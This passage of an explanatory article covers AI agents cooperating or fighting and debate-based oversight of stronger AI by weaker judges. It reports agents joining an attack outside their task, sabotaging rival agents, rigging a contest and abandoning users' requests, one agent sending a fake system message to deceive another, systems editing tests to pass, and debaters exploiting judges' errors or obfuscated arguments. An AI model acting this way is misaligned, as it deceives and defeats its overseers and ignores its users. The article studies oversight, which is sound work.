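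Cassel and colleagues do not claim to have found a link between models' regard for other systems and collusion. They saw no covert sabotage, and cannot tell whether the models cared about other systems, copied human manners or disliked signs of distress. They also describe a real incident that is hard to explain, in which roughly 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack that was outside their task and involved the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents joined out of "a general inclination to help their peers", and that some risked their own scores to help. The agents may have had regard for each other, or they may have treated the whole group as a single self. Other commentators think the agents were acting on a prior commitment, or that earlier training in groups had rewarded such sacrifices.

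### Agents that fight each other

Anthropic found the opposite behaviour when agents had incompatible tasks. In an experiment based on behaviour they had seen in real use, researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one server and asked each to rewrite the same software. One copy had to use the programming language Rust, for example, and another TypeScript. None of them knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs for each of several models.

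Every model tested soon treated the other agents' interference as deliberate. The agents stopped each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own code as a rival's. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. The agents in each run were copies of a single model, the case where one might most expect AI systems to side with each other, but their shared training did not outweigh their different instructions.

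Yet some agents made peace. They worked out that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile, removed their harmful code and often asked a person to step in. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, but 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5, one of the most capable models in the study, ended in a truce. Even so, the Mythos models often locked their rivals out before negotiating.

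The truces partly support Yudkowsky's view that capable rivals will find a deal. Only one language could win, but a fight that left the software unusable was bad for all three agents, so they had a reason to bargain. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents organised a contest of which language ran fastest. The Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When Rust won, the other two agents accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for. Nobody had told the agents to hold a contest, and nobody enforced the result. But the agents were resolving a conflict that people had created, and they had no plan to escape human control.

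In the experiment by Cassel and colleagues, agents also sometimes tried to deceive each other when one refused to give up its places in the queue. In one case, a Gemini agent used a fake system message to tell a Kimi agent that the simulation had ended and that it should cancel its jobs. The targets usually saw through such messages.

More capable models may be better at catching liars, too. In another experiment by Anthropic, a model had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. The reports overlapped, so the model could catch a lie by comparing them. One scout lied at a fixed rate, but nobody warned the model that any of them might. As that rate rose, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent. But Anthropic had scripted the scouts, and a superintelligence could keep its lies more consistent with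 the honest reports.

### What the explanations predict

None of these studies tests superintelligence. Several used small or inexpensive models, and the agents mostly had a single task to finish, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about systems with lasting aims of their own. The results therefore bear on superintelligence only indirectly, to the extent that the reasons behind them would also apply to it.

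If agents cover for each other because they gain from it, more capable agents should find more opportunities to do so. Once they no longer gain from it, they should also stop sooner than Cahyono's agents did, because a system that deliberately pursues a reward has no reason to continue out of habit. As long as people control what the agents want, they can use this by rewarding correct objections, as Christiano proposes, or by replacing a rule that nobody can satisfy. But a superintelligence that expected to gain half the universe by keeping silent would have little reason to speak up for points in a game.

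Imitation is less of a concern for superintelligence in particular. A system that understands its instructions well has less need to learn from other systems what those instructions permit. Claude Opus 5.5 ignored the cheats it saw, though this may be because of how Anthropic trained it rather than how capable it is. But greater ability could also make copying worse, because an agent has to be skilled enough to use the trick it sees. In either case, imitation would spread existing bad behaviour but would not give superintelligences a reason to start it.

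Similar training could become a stronger cause of cooperation as systems improve. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models were more favourable to the kind of reasoning that leads similar players to cooperate. Gradient Institute's report on shared mistakes supports the same conclusion. But similarity is only a reason to expect the systems to act alike, so they would all inform on each other if each concluded that it would do better by informing.

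The evidence on models' regard for each other is mixed. When Cassel and colleagues asked Claude to run experiments on 66 models of different sizes, Claude expressed more concern for the larger ones, so it might be especially protective of a very large system. But the replication of Potter's study tested four sizes of one model, Qwen3.5, and found that the larger versions were generally less protective of their peers, though the decline was uneven. Developers may be able to reduce this regard through training, but that would not answer Yudkowsky's argument, which does not depend on it.

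## How could a weak judge learn the truth from two stronger rivals?

Even if two AI systems compete to convince a judge and do not collude, the judge still has to decide who is right about matters that both systems understand far better. Debate is meant to solve this by making the systems narrow their disagreement to something the judge can check.

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number, before the judge picks a winner. The judge might be told to choose whichever system "said the most useful true thing". The debates are mainly for training. If they make the systems honest, people can later ask one system a question and accept its answer without a debate.

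Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on the liar having to defend every part of a false case while the opponent has to expose only one. In human debating competitions, by contrast, speakers lose marks if they leave any of the other side's points unanswered.

### One wrong invoice in a million

Suppose a company has a million invoices and two AI systems disagree about the total. One, the claimant, says it is $52,000,300. The other, the challenger, says it is $52,000,000, which is correct. The judge can read an invoice and add two numbers, but doesn't have time to add up all the invoices.

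The claimant must state a total for each half of the invoices, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to $52,000,300. If they do, at least one of them is false, because two true figures would add up to the true total. The challenger picks a half with a false figure, and the claimant has to split that half in the same way. The table shows some of the rounds.

| Rounds played | Invoices still in dispute | Claimant's total | True total |
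|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | $52,000,300 | $52,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | $26,100,300 | $26,100,000 |
| 2 | 250,000 | $12,950,300 | $12,950,000 |
| 10 | 977 | $50,912 | $50,612 |
| 19 | 2 | $467 | $167 |
| 20 | 1 | $412 | $112 |

After 20 rounds, one invoice remains. The judge reads it and sees that it is for $112, so the claimant loses. The judge has done 20 additions and read one invoice. With a billion invoices, the debate would take 30 rounds.

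If the claimant's total is wrong, it can move the error between parts but can't remove it. It could overstate one half by $500 and understate the other by $200, but then the challenger could dispute either half. If the total is correct, the claimant can give the true figure for every part and win whichever parts the challenger disputes. The honest side therefore has a winning strategy in both roles.

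The challenger must be able to tell which half is false. This is easy for a system that can add up the invoices itself, but the method would fail against an obfuscated argument, which is a long false argument whose error neither debater can locate.

The claimant must also commit to a figure before it knows which half the challenger will dispute. Irving and colleagues tested whether such commitment helps in a small experiment, with a simple image-recognition program as the judge. Two AI systems saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, six in all. One system argued for the correct digit and the other tried to mislead the judge. The honest system won 88.9 per cent of the time when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but 74.4 per cent when the liar could win by getting the judge to pick any wrong digit. Without a debate, the judge recognised 59.4 per cent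 of digits from six random pixels, though it had to choose among ten digits instead of two.

### What such a judge can decide

Halving also works on questions that no computer could answer by brute force. Irving and colleagues use it to count the primes among numbers with up to 100 binary digits. There are about 10³⁰ such numbers, too many to test one by one, but two debaters can halve the range 100 times, leaving the judge a single number to test.

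Researchers can use complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to work out how difficult a question a judge can settle this way. If a judge is limited to polynomial time, the number of steps it can take grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If that power is three, the judge can take up to a million steps on a question of 100 symbols.

The class PSPACE contains all the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A limit on memory restricts a computer less than a limit on time, because the computer can reuse memory. For example, counting up to 10³⁰ takes 10³⁰ steps, but the counter needs only about 100 binary digits. PSPACE includes the question of who wins a game of Go with perfect play, if the rules limit the number of moves. It also includes questions about the outcome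 of a very long simulation, as long as its state at any moment fits in the memory.

Irving and colleagues proved that, with optimal play, a polynomial-time judge can decide every question in PSPACE by holding a debate. They relied on an older result, which is that any such question can take the form of a game between a Yes player and a No player. The game has a polynomial number of moves, and a simple procedure *H* determines who has won. The answer to a question *q* is yes exactly when

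∃*x*₁ ∀*y*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*y*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂, …) = 1.

In words, Yes has a first move *x*₁ such that, whatever reply *y*₁ No makes, Yes has a next move *x*₂, and so on, ending in a game that *H* scores as a win for Yes. The debaters play the two sides, and the judge runs *H* on the finished game. If both sides play perfectly, the judge needs to see only one game, even though the number of possible games may be astronomical.

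The theorem assumes that

- both debaters always find the best move, which may take unlimited computing power;
- they care only about winning the debate;
- the judge carries out the procedure *H* without mistakes;
- people can state the question precisely enough to write *H* down in advance;
- the debaters can't fake the evidence they show the judge.

Real systems won't play perfectly, so they must at least be about equally strong. Otherwise the stronger one could tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. Irving and colleagues suggest using two copies of the same network. They call the theorem an analogy, since they don't expect any practical AI system to solve all of PSPACE. But it gives them hope that the debaters' ability, not the judge's, will limit what debate can achieve.

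The idea is older than research on AI safety. In *The Noisy Oracle Problem*, first presented in 1988, Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1990) studied a judge who consults two all-powerful oracles without knowing which one tells the truth and which one lies. They compared the oracles to two lawyers who have spent a long time on a case that the judge must settle quickly. If the oracles disagree about who would win a certain game, the judge makes them play it against each other. Feige and colleagues proved that such a judge can decide every question in PSPACE.

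Their method also works with many liars, as long as one oracle is truthful. The judge picks two oracles that disagree, has them play, dismisses the loser, and repeats this until the remaining oracles agree. The truthful oracle never loses, so it always remains, and the agreed answer is true. With nineteen liars and one truthful oracle, the judge needs at most nineteen games. The liars gain nothing by agreeing on their answers in advance, because the truthful oracle will still contradict them. But the truthful oracle has to play as well as the liars do, so one honest AI system among much stronger liars would not be enough.

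### Is a rival necessary?

In 1989, Adi Shamir showed that a single untrusted system, called a prover, can prove as much to a judge as two rivals can, provided that the judge asks random questions. The result is written IP = PSPACE, with IP short for "interactive proof". In *Lecture 14*, Barrington and Maciel (2000) find it surprising that a judge's coin tosses can replace a clever opponent.

Random questions help because a liar can't prepare for them. Suppose a prover claims that two complicated formulas always give the same result, and neither formula contains a power of *x* higher than 100. If the formulas differ, they can agree for at most 100 values of *x*. A judge who picks *x* at random from a million values has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing the lie. Shamir's proof turns any question in PSPACE into a series of similar checks.

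A judge can do even more with several provers that can't communicate with each other, because it can question them separately, as police question suspects in different rooms. No prover knows what the judge has asked the others, so they can avoid contradictions only by sticking to one fixed story, which the judge can test at random points. This lets a polynomial-time judge decide every question in NEXP, a class that includes PSPACE. When the answer to a NEXP question is yes, a proof exists, but it may be exponentially long. For a question of 100 symbols, it might have 10³⁰ steps. The result is known as MIP = NEXP, where the M stands for "multi-prover".

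These provers don't have to be rivals. They may all want to deceive the judge, and may agree on a plan before the questions begin. But if they can talk during the questioning, they can coordinate their answers and act as a single prover, so the judge can again decide only problems in PSPACE. An overseer who relied on this method would need to stop superintelligences from exchanging messages while they answer, even though they could safely be allowed to conspire beforehand.

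However, the proofs of both results need an exact mathematical description of how to check an answer. Shamir's method replaces 1 (true) and 0 (false) with other numbers, such as 7. A person can say whether a clause in a contract is fair, but can't give a verdict on a clause in which some fact has the value 7. In the theory, human judgement is a black box, which gives answers but can't be rewritten as a formula. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) proved that for almost all black boxes, a single prover can no longer convince the judge of every true answer in PSPACE.

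Debate doesn't have this problem, because the debaters play the game and the judge consults the black box when necessary. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano later added cross-examination, in which a debater can question separate copies of its opponent. None of the copies knows what the others have said, so they have to give consistent answers, like provers in separate rooms. Buhl and colleagues note that with cross-examination and perfect play, debate can answer any question in NEXP.

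| Who advises the judge | What a polynomial-time judge can decide | Does this hold with a black box? |
|---|---|---|
| One prover, no random questions | NP (a "yes" has a proof of polynomial length) | Yes |
| One prover, random questions | PSPACE | Not in general |
| Several provers that can't communicate | NEXP | Not in general |
| Several provers that can communicate | PSPACE | Not in general |
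| Two debaters | PSPACE | Yes |
| Two debaters with cross-examination | NEXP | Yes |

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They therefore looked for cases in which one prover is enough even with a black box. One is a conclusion that would survive a few mistakes. Suppose an AI system's conclusion depends on a million human judgements, and could be false only if the system misreported at least 1 per cent of them. If the conclusion is false, a judge who checks 500 of the judgements at random will find an error more than 99 per cent of the time.

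But if a single error can reverse the conclusion, those 500 checks have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it. A rival that knows where the error is can point to it, so the judge needs only one check. Chen and colleagues reply that people make mistakes, so a conclusion that depends on every one of their judgements isn't worth much anyway.

### How much do people have to check?

The original theorem lets debaters use unlimited computing power, so an honest system could be unable to do the work needed to beat a liar. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that avoid this. If a problem takes *T* steps to solve, the honest side needs only about *T* log *T* steps to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

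One of their examples is an AI system that drafts a long contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. The system writes out all the reasoning behind the draft. Its opponent looks for a mistake and points to one step, and people judge only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the contract is.

People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version for uncertain judgements. Suppose a system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods. The system has to predict what share of people would agree about the flaw, say three quarters. If its opponent disputes the prediction, a group of people vote, and the system wins if the result is close enough to three quarters.

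The honest side wins such a debate at least 60 per cent of the time. Taking the majority result of 101 debates would raise that to about 98 per cent.

A fixed number of human judgements can still be very large. Under the published rules for uncertain judgements, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million votes, even when a one-point change in every vote share would change the probability of the final answer by no more than one percentage point. An answer ten times as sensitive takes a hundred times as many votes. The theorem limits how the number of votes grows as the reasoning gets longer, but the method would need far fewer votes to be practical.

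It also covers only reasoning that people could check themselves if they had time to read all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI system may reach conclusions through computations that can't be written out in human-readable form at a manageable length. For superintelligence, this may be a more serious limit than the number of votes.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, later worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no values) that the judge must look at to be sure of deciding correctly. They represent a computation as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The claimant writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger gives the number of one gate whose output is wrong.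 The judge reads that number and then three more bits, which are the gate's two inputs and its stated output. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge therefore reads at most

log₂ *s* + 3 bits.

This comes to 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. In the dispute over invoices, the claimant would write down all its subtotals at once, and the challenger would point to one wrong addition or one misread invoice. The judge would check only that step instead of doing 20 additions.

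The judge can't do much better than this. Each bit the judge reads at most doubles the number of places the debate could lead to, so a judge who reads 20 bits can be led to only about a million. If the answer depends on more facts than that, some of them could never affect the verdict.

Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues had already shown, in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995), that a judge who accepts a small chance of error can read even less of the debate. They compared this judge to a voter too busy to hear more than a few sound bites. If the debaters use the right format, the judge needs only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits of the debate to decide any question in PSPACE. The judge can also read the question in full, which doesn't count toward that number.

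The number of bits is a poor measure of how hard each check is. Anyone can check a gate that combines two bits, but a single step in a legal argument may take an expert a day to check.

How much checking an argument needs also depends on how easily one error could overturn it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that defends a statistical assumption in its research. People would accept the assumption if most published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. The system claims that two thirds of them do, and lists them. If the true share is no more than half, at least a quarter of the listed papers don't belong there. A challenger that checks 20 of them at random will find a false entry more than 99 per cent of the time.

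But if the claimant says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, one false entry could reverse the result, and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find it. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the challenger can win by showing that the argument is this fragile. The claimant therefore has to find a less fragile argument, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

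A paper's claims may rest on other papers, so the debate may have to go down several layers. If the challenger has a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at each of five layers, it will reach a false claim at the bottom about once in 4⁵ = 1,024 attempts. If each paper rests on 99 others, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion checks. Li and colleagues proved that no debate method that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on the same argument.

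### Proofs that need no rival

A weak checker can settle some questions without a rival or any human judgement of the argument. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a simple program checks every step against fixed rules of logic. The check doesn't require any understanding of why the proof works, and persuasive wording can't change the result. Even if a hostile superintelligence wrote the proof, people could rely on the theorem once a sound checker had accepted it.

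Researchers verified AI results in mathematics this way in 2026. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had also used Lean to check their 2023 theorem about debates with uncertain human judgements. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, since an AI system could prove a theorem that looks like the one they wanted but uses a slightly different definition.

Formal proofs can't always replace debate, even when a question can be stated exactly. A proof that White wins from a given Go position may have to cover every possible reply by Black, which could make it too long for any computer to store. A debate about the same position needs only one game if both players are perfect.

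Most questions people would ask a superintelligence can't be stated exactly. Li and colleagues describe an AI system that carries out a social science research project. Its instructions would probably not mention every bad practice, such as comparing hundreds of groups and reporting only the most surprising result. Automatic checks can also miss what people wanted. AI systems have passed programming tests by editing the tests instead of writing code that works.

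A debate about such a project would end with a person judging one small question, such as whether a particular study is sound. The theorems define a correct answer by that judgment, so they can't show whether the person is right.

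## When can the wrong side win although the rivals really compete?

In the dispute over a million invoices, the challenger could find the false half by adding up the invoices itself. If neither debater has a way to find the false part of an argument, the argument may survive even though the challenger tries its hardest to refute it.

### Errors that nobody can find

Suppose two AI systems disagree about whether a very large number is prime. A computer can often prove that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If *p* is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by *p* always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ (16,384) by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 can't be prime. This proof doesn't reveal the factors 3 and 5. For a number with hundreds of digits, the remainder is still quick to calculate, but nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to find the factors.

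A liar claims that such a number is prime. It divides the possible factors into two ranges, equally likely to contain one as far as anyone can tell, and states that neither range contains a factor. The honest debater knows from the remainder that one of these statements is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. If it guesses, it has an even chance of being right in each round. After 20 rounds, it will have guessed right every time in only about one debate in a million. In the rest, it ends up attacking a true statement.

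In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano used a similar example to explain obfuscated arguments. They didn't expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on a search nobody can carry out. But a liar can build obfuscated arguments that are harder to spot.

To defend a false conclusion F, the liar picks a related claim A that seems as likely to be true as false. It then argues in two steps:

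1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, step 1 is wrong. If A is true, step 2 is wrong, because F is false. So exactly one step is wrong, but a debater who can't tell whether A is true doesn't know which. The liar can support each step with two more in the same way, using new uncertain claims, so that exactly one of the four is wrong. After 20 rounds of splitting, the argument has about a million steps, and each has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being the wrong one.

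Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in trials that used people in place of AI systems. *Writeup*, an earlier account of the trials, describes two experts debating physics questions before a judge, who had to reason well but know little physics. One expert honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one.

The researchers changed the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from being evasive or shifting the meaning of their words, but the debaters could still use obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying, including problems about icebergs and a ball on a string. Nothing at the early branches of the argument showed which half contained the mistake, and checking every step seemed to be the only way to find it.

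A judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones are often long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 steps. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to favour the honest side. Even a judge who is 99 per cent sure of each of 30 independent steps should be only 74 per cent sure that all of them are right.

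The liar can also attack a sound argument by insisting that it contains an error somewhere. The judge then hears the same complaint about a sound argument and an obfuscated one, and a few spot checks will probably find nothing wrong with either. An honest expert who has solved hundreds of similar problems may sense that the opponent's approach is suspicious, but that feeling is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check.

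Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be able to verify only arguments that are either short enough to check for a single error or robust enough to be right unless they contain many errors. The original theorem covered a much wider range, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only conclusions whose whole proof they could write out for a judge to check.

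A larger capability gap probably makes obfuscation worse. An expert can often reach a conclusion quickly using concepts that a layperson lacks, but an argument the layperson can follow may be far longer, and each extra step is another place to hide an error. Making both debaters more capable doesn't necessarily help, because even if the honest one can find errors it used to miss, the dishonest one can move on to harder problems.

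### Estimating instead of searching

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a way for the honest side to win without finding the error. One AI system, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, says how likely the prover's claims are to be true. The debate works as follows:

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator states a probability for the claim under debate.
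2. The prover breaks the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how the truth of each depends on the others.
4. The prover chooses one of them for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until the chosen claim is small enough for a person to judge.

The prover scores by correctly predicting whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and it scores more for a larger error. In the last round, the person's judgement reveals the error. In earlier rounds, the error is found by comparing the estimator's probability for a claim with the probabilities it then gives to the smaller claims beneath it. The prover also earns a small reward when its answer agrees with the estimator's opening estimate. The estimator's score falls by whatever the prover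 gains.

Suppose the prover defends a false conclusion with ten steps, one of which is wrong, and neither system can identify which. The estimator rejects the conclusion and assigns each step an equal chance of being the only wrong one. It therefore gives every step a 90 per cent chance of being right.

The prover now has to say where the estimator is mistaken. If it picks a step at random and calls 0.9 too low, it gains 0.1 if a person finds the step right and loses 0.9 if the person finds it wrong. Its average gain is

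0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover also gains nothing on average by claiming that 0.9 is too high. It could gain if it knew which step was wrong, but an estimator of similar ability could then work that out too, and would lower its probability for that step. Obfuscation no longer helps the prover, because it makes the wrong step impossible for the prover itself to find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy the prover adopts, there is an estimator that ensures the prover gains almost nothing from lying, on average, and that doesn't need vastly more computing power. But the bound on that extra power includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each round. With ten claims, this factor is about a billion, so the prover must split its arguments into only a few pieces at a time. The proof also doesn't give developers a practical way to build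 the estimator, because its procedure needs the true answers at every step. They would have to hope that ordinary training finds something as good.

### Why the argument has to be stable

An estimator can use the same tactic against an honest prover. Suppose all ten steps are right and the conclusion depends on every one of them. A dishonest estimator could say that exactly one is wrong and give each a 90 per cent chance of being right. It would be completely wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each step, so an honest prover would gain only 0.1 by choosing a step and having a person confirm it. If every step rests on ten more, and so on for six levels, the gain at the bottom shrinks to one millionth. Such a small reward for honesty would be hard to detect in training.

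Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover to have a stable argument, in which small errors about the parts can't have a large effect on the whole. They call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability

ρ × ε

of changing. The smaller ρ is, the safer the argument. For a chain of ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10. For a claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do, ρ is 4 however many studies there are. To deny that claim, the estimator would have to be wrong by at least 0.25 about some study, which gives an honest prover something worthwhile to win.

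The stakes also grow by a factor of ρ each round. Otherwise a dishonest estimator could gain more in the early rounds than it lost when a person finally caught it.

The protocol rejects an unstable argument from the prover even if the argument is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safe way to fail, since the protocol can't distinguish unstable true arguments from unstable false ones. But this could exclude much of what people want to know. A mathematical proof, for example, is typically unstable, because one bad step can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical claims and using the estimator only for conclusions that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence. Buhl and colleagues note that the protocol would be of little use if most important questions lacked stable arguments.

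The first version of the 2025 paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and a July 2026 revision lists them as co-authors. The new protocol by Li and colleagues lets the challenger win by showing that an argument is too fragile. Its guarantee is stronger because it holds for each individual question, whereas the estimator wins only on average. But the protocol requires the same stability, so it doesn't help with fragile arguments either.

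In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play the prover-estimator game, using questions about long passages of text, but the training failed. The smallest model's accuracy as an estimator stayed around 60 per cent, and its reward as a prover was mostly negative. In a sample debate by a larger model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach. Their result suggests that the game is hard to learn. However, it leaves the theory untested in the most important cases, because they didn't test obfuscated arguments and their largest model had only eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than leading models have.

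In theory, the capability gap between the systems and the judge does not weaken this protocol if the prover can reduce its case to a stable argument about things the judge understands. A gap between the prover and the estimator is more dangerous, because a much stronger prover could spot errors in the estimator's probabilities that the estimator can't correct.

### When the judge makes predictable mistakes

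Even when a debate finds the exact point of disagreement, the wrong side can win if the judge gets that point wrong. Suppose the person who reads the invoices always mistakes a certain style of handwritten 1 for a 7. One of the million invoices is for $100, and this person would read it as $700. The claimant overstates the total by $600 by claiming that this invoice is for $700.

The honest challenger traces the error through 20 rounds to the invoice, but the judge misreads the invoice as $700 and declares the claimant the winner. The challenger had no better move, because every figure that doesn't include this invoice is correct. Repeating the debate doesn't help, since the judge will misread the invoice every time.

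The wrong side can win by exploiting a judge's predictable errors, which is called judge hacking. The prover-estimator protocol doesn't prevent this. The estimator scores best by predicting what the person will say, so if the person is predictably wrong, it will learn to be wrong too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind found that training a single model on an AI judge's scores also leads it to exploit the judge's errors.

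Such mistakes are more likely on some tasks than on others. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that safety research contains many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An online version of the paper adds that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, if ten studies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least six are wrong is about 1 in 7,000. If all ten rely on the same survey, which has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, the chance that all ten are wrong is 1 in 10. A judge who treats the studies as independent will be far too confident, even after checking that each one followed sound methods.

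A larger capability gap makes judge hacking worse because stronger debaters can find rarer mistakes. If a judge is wrong about one basic question in 10,000, a debater that can try 1,000 different questions has about a 10 per cent chance of finding a mistake to exploit, while one that can try 100,000 is almost certain to find one. People now also have some protection from knowing things the models don't, but this advantage shrinks as models improve and may disappear. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work on supervising AI and found that such knowledge was probably part of the reason the human evaluators had done well.

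### Would a jury be harder to fool?

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. They call urgently for solutions and argue that a diverse jury could reduce the risk, because other judges may not share one judge's predictable mistakes.

To estimate how much this could help, suppose each judge is predictably wrong about 1 per cent of questions, the jury decides by majority, and the debaters can steer a dispute to any of a million questions. The table shows how many questions, on average, a liar could win by exploiting the jury's errors. In the last column, all the judges share a tenth of their errors and the rest are independent.

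| Number of judges | All errors independent | A tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 298 | 1,242 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,007 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 1,000 |
| 11 | 0.0004 | 1,000 |

If the jurors' errors were independent, a jury of eleven would almost certainly leave the liar nothing to exploit, but if they shared the same errors, 1,000 weak points would remain however large the jury grew. The jury would still judge 99.9 per cent of randomly chosen questions correctly, but a liar would look for the ones it gets wrong. As Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues also stress that a jury must withstand the worst claim the debaters can reach.

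Their analysis leaves open how diverse the judges should be, how much to trust their stated confidence, whether they should discuss the case, and whether juries should include both people and AI systems. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also lists how to weight judges' responses among its research problems.

AI judges may be too alike to form a good jury. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a specialised judging model was confidently wrong. A jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them. The reference answers may be at fault in some of these cases, but a jury that agrees so closely offers little protection against the errors its members share. Human juries have a similar weakness, since people of every background are prone to some of the same reasoning errors. A liar far more capable than the jury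 would have the best chance of finding those errors.

### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a remedy that doesn't require knowing where the judge's errors are. It assumes only that the judge is wrong about at most a small share ε of questions. The debater attacking a claim may then replace the judge's answers with its own on up to that share of questions.

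In the invoice example, the challenger could mark the invoices whose handwriting is confusing and correct the $700 to $100. But a dishonest challenger could also replace correct readings with false ones. The claimant can therefore win only with an argument that would hold even if the answers to any ε share of the questions were wrong.

This makes it impossible to prove an exact total, since changing one invoice would alter it, but an honest claimant could still prove a less precise claim. Suppose ε is 0.1 per cent and no invoice is for more than $1,000. The challenger can change at most 1,000 invoices and lower the total by at most $1 million. If the true total is $52 million, the claimant can still prove that it is more than $50 million.

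The challenger would have to decide in advance which questions to mark, and a full list could be too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of the challenger before the debate and asking it about each question separately, resetting its memory every time. Overseers could test the copy on random questions to make sure it doesn't overrule the judge too often. But the copy would have to work out a lot before the debate began.

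The value of ε also depends on which questions it covers. A judge might get only one in 1,000 ordinary questions wrong, but trained debaters might lead the judge to strange questions that people usually get wrong. Developers can see which questions the debaters produce, but they would still have to assume that the judge is right about most of them.

Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε without known right answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise could sometimes provide better answers. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise ε until the AI system stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly. He conceded that this method bases the limit on competitiveness rather than safety.

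A comment on the proposal also pointed out that the rule could block true claims as well as false ones. Suppose a judge can say whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. Only a tiny share of all possible programs is relevant to that one, so the challenger could overrule every relevant answer and stay within its limit. Basing the limit on the questions that arise in the debate would avoid this, but developers would then need to know how often the judge is wrong about them.

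This remedy works less well as the capability gap widens. Stronger debaters can lead people further from the questions they usually answer well, so ε needs to be larger, and the larger ε is, the fewer true claims anyone can prove.

### When no fact settles the dispute

Two AI systems can agree on every fact and still disagree about what people should do. Suppose a city can afford only a hospital or a flood wall. Both systems agree on how many lives each would save and when, but one argues that people alive now should come first, and the other that future residents count equally. Halving the dispute to narrow it would leave the judge with a choice between values, which no document, such as an invoice, could settle.

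Irving and colleagues meant debate to cover questions of value, because they hoped it would help AI systems learn complex human goals and preferences. On such questions, a debate can at best find the answer that follows from the judge's own views, which works if those views are consistent.

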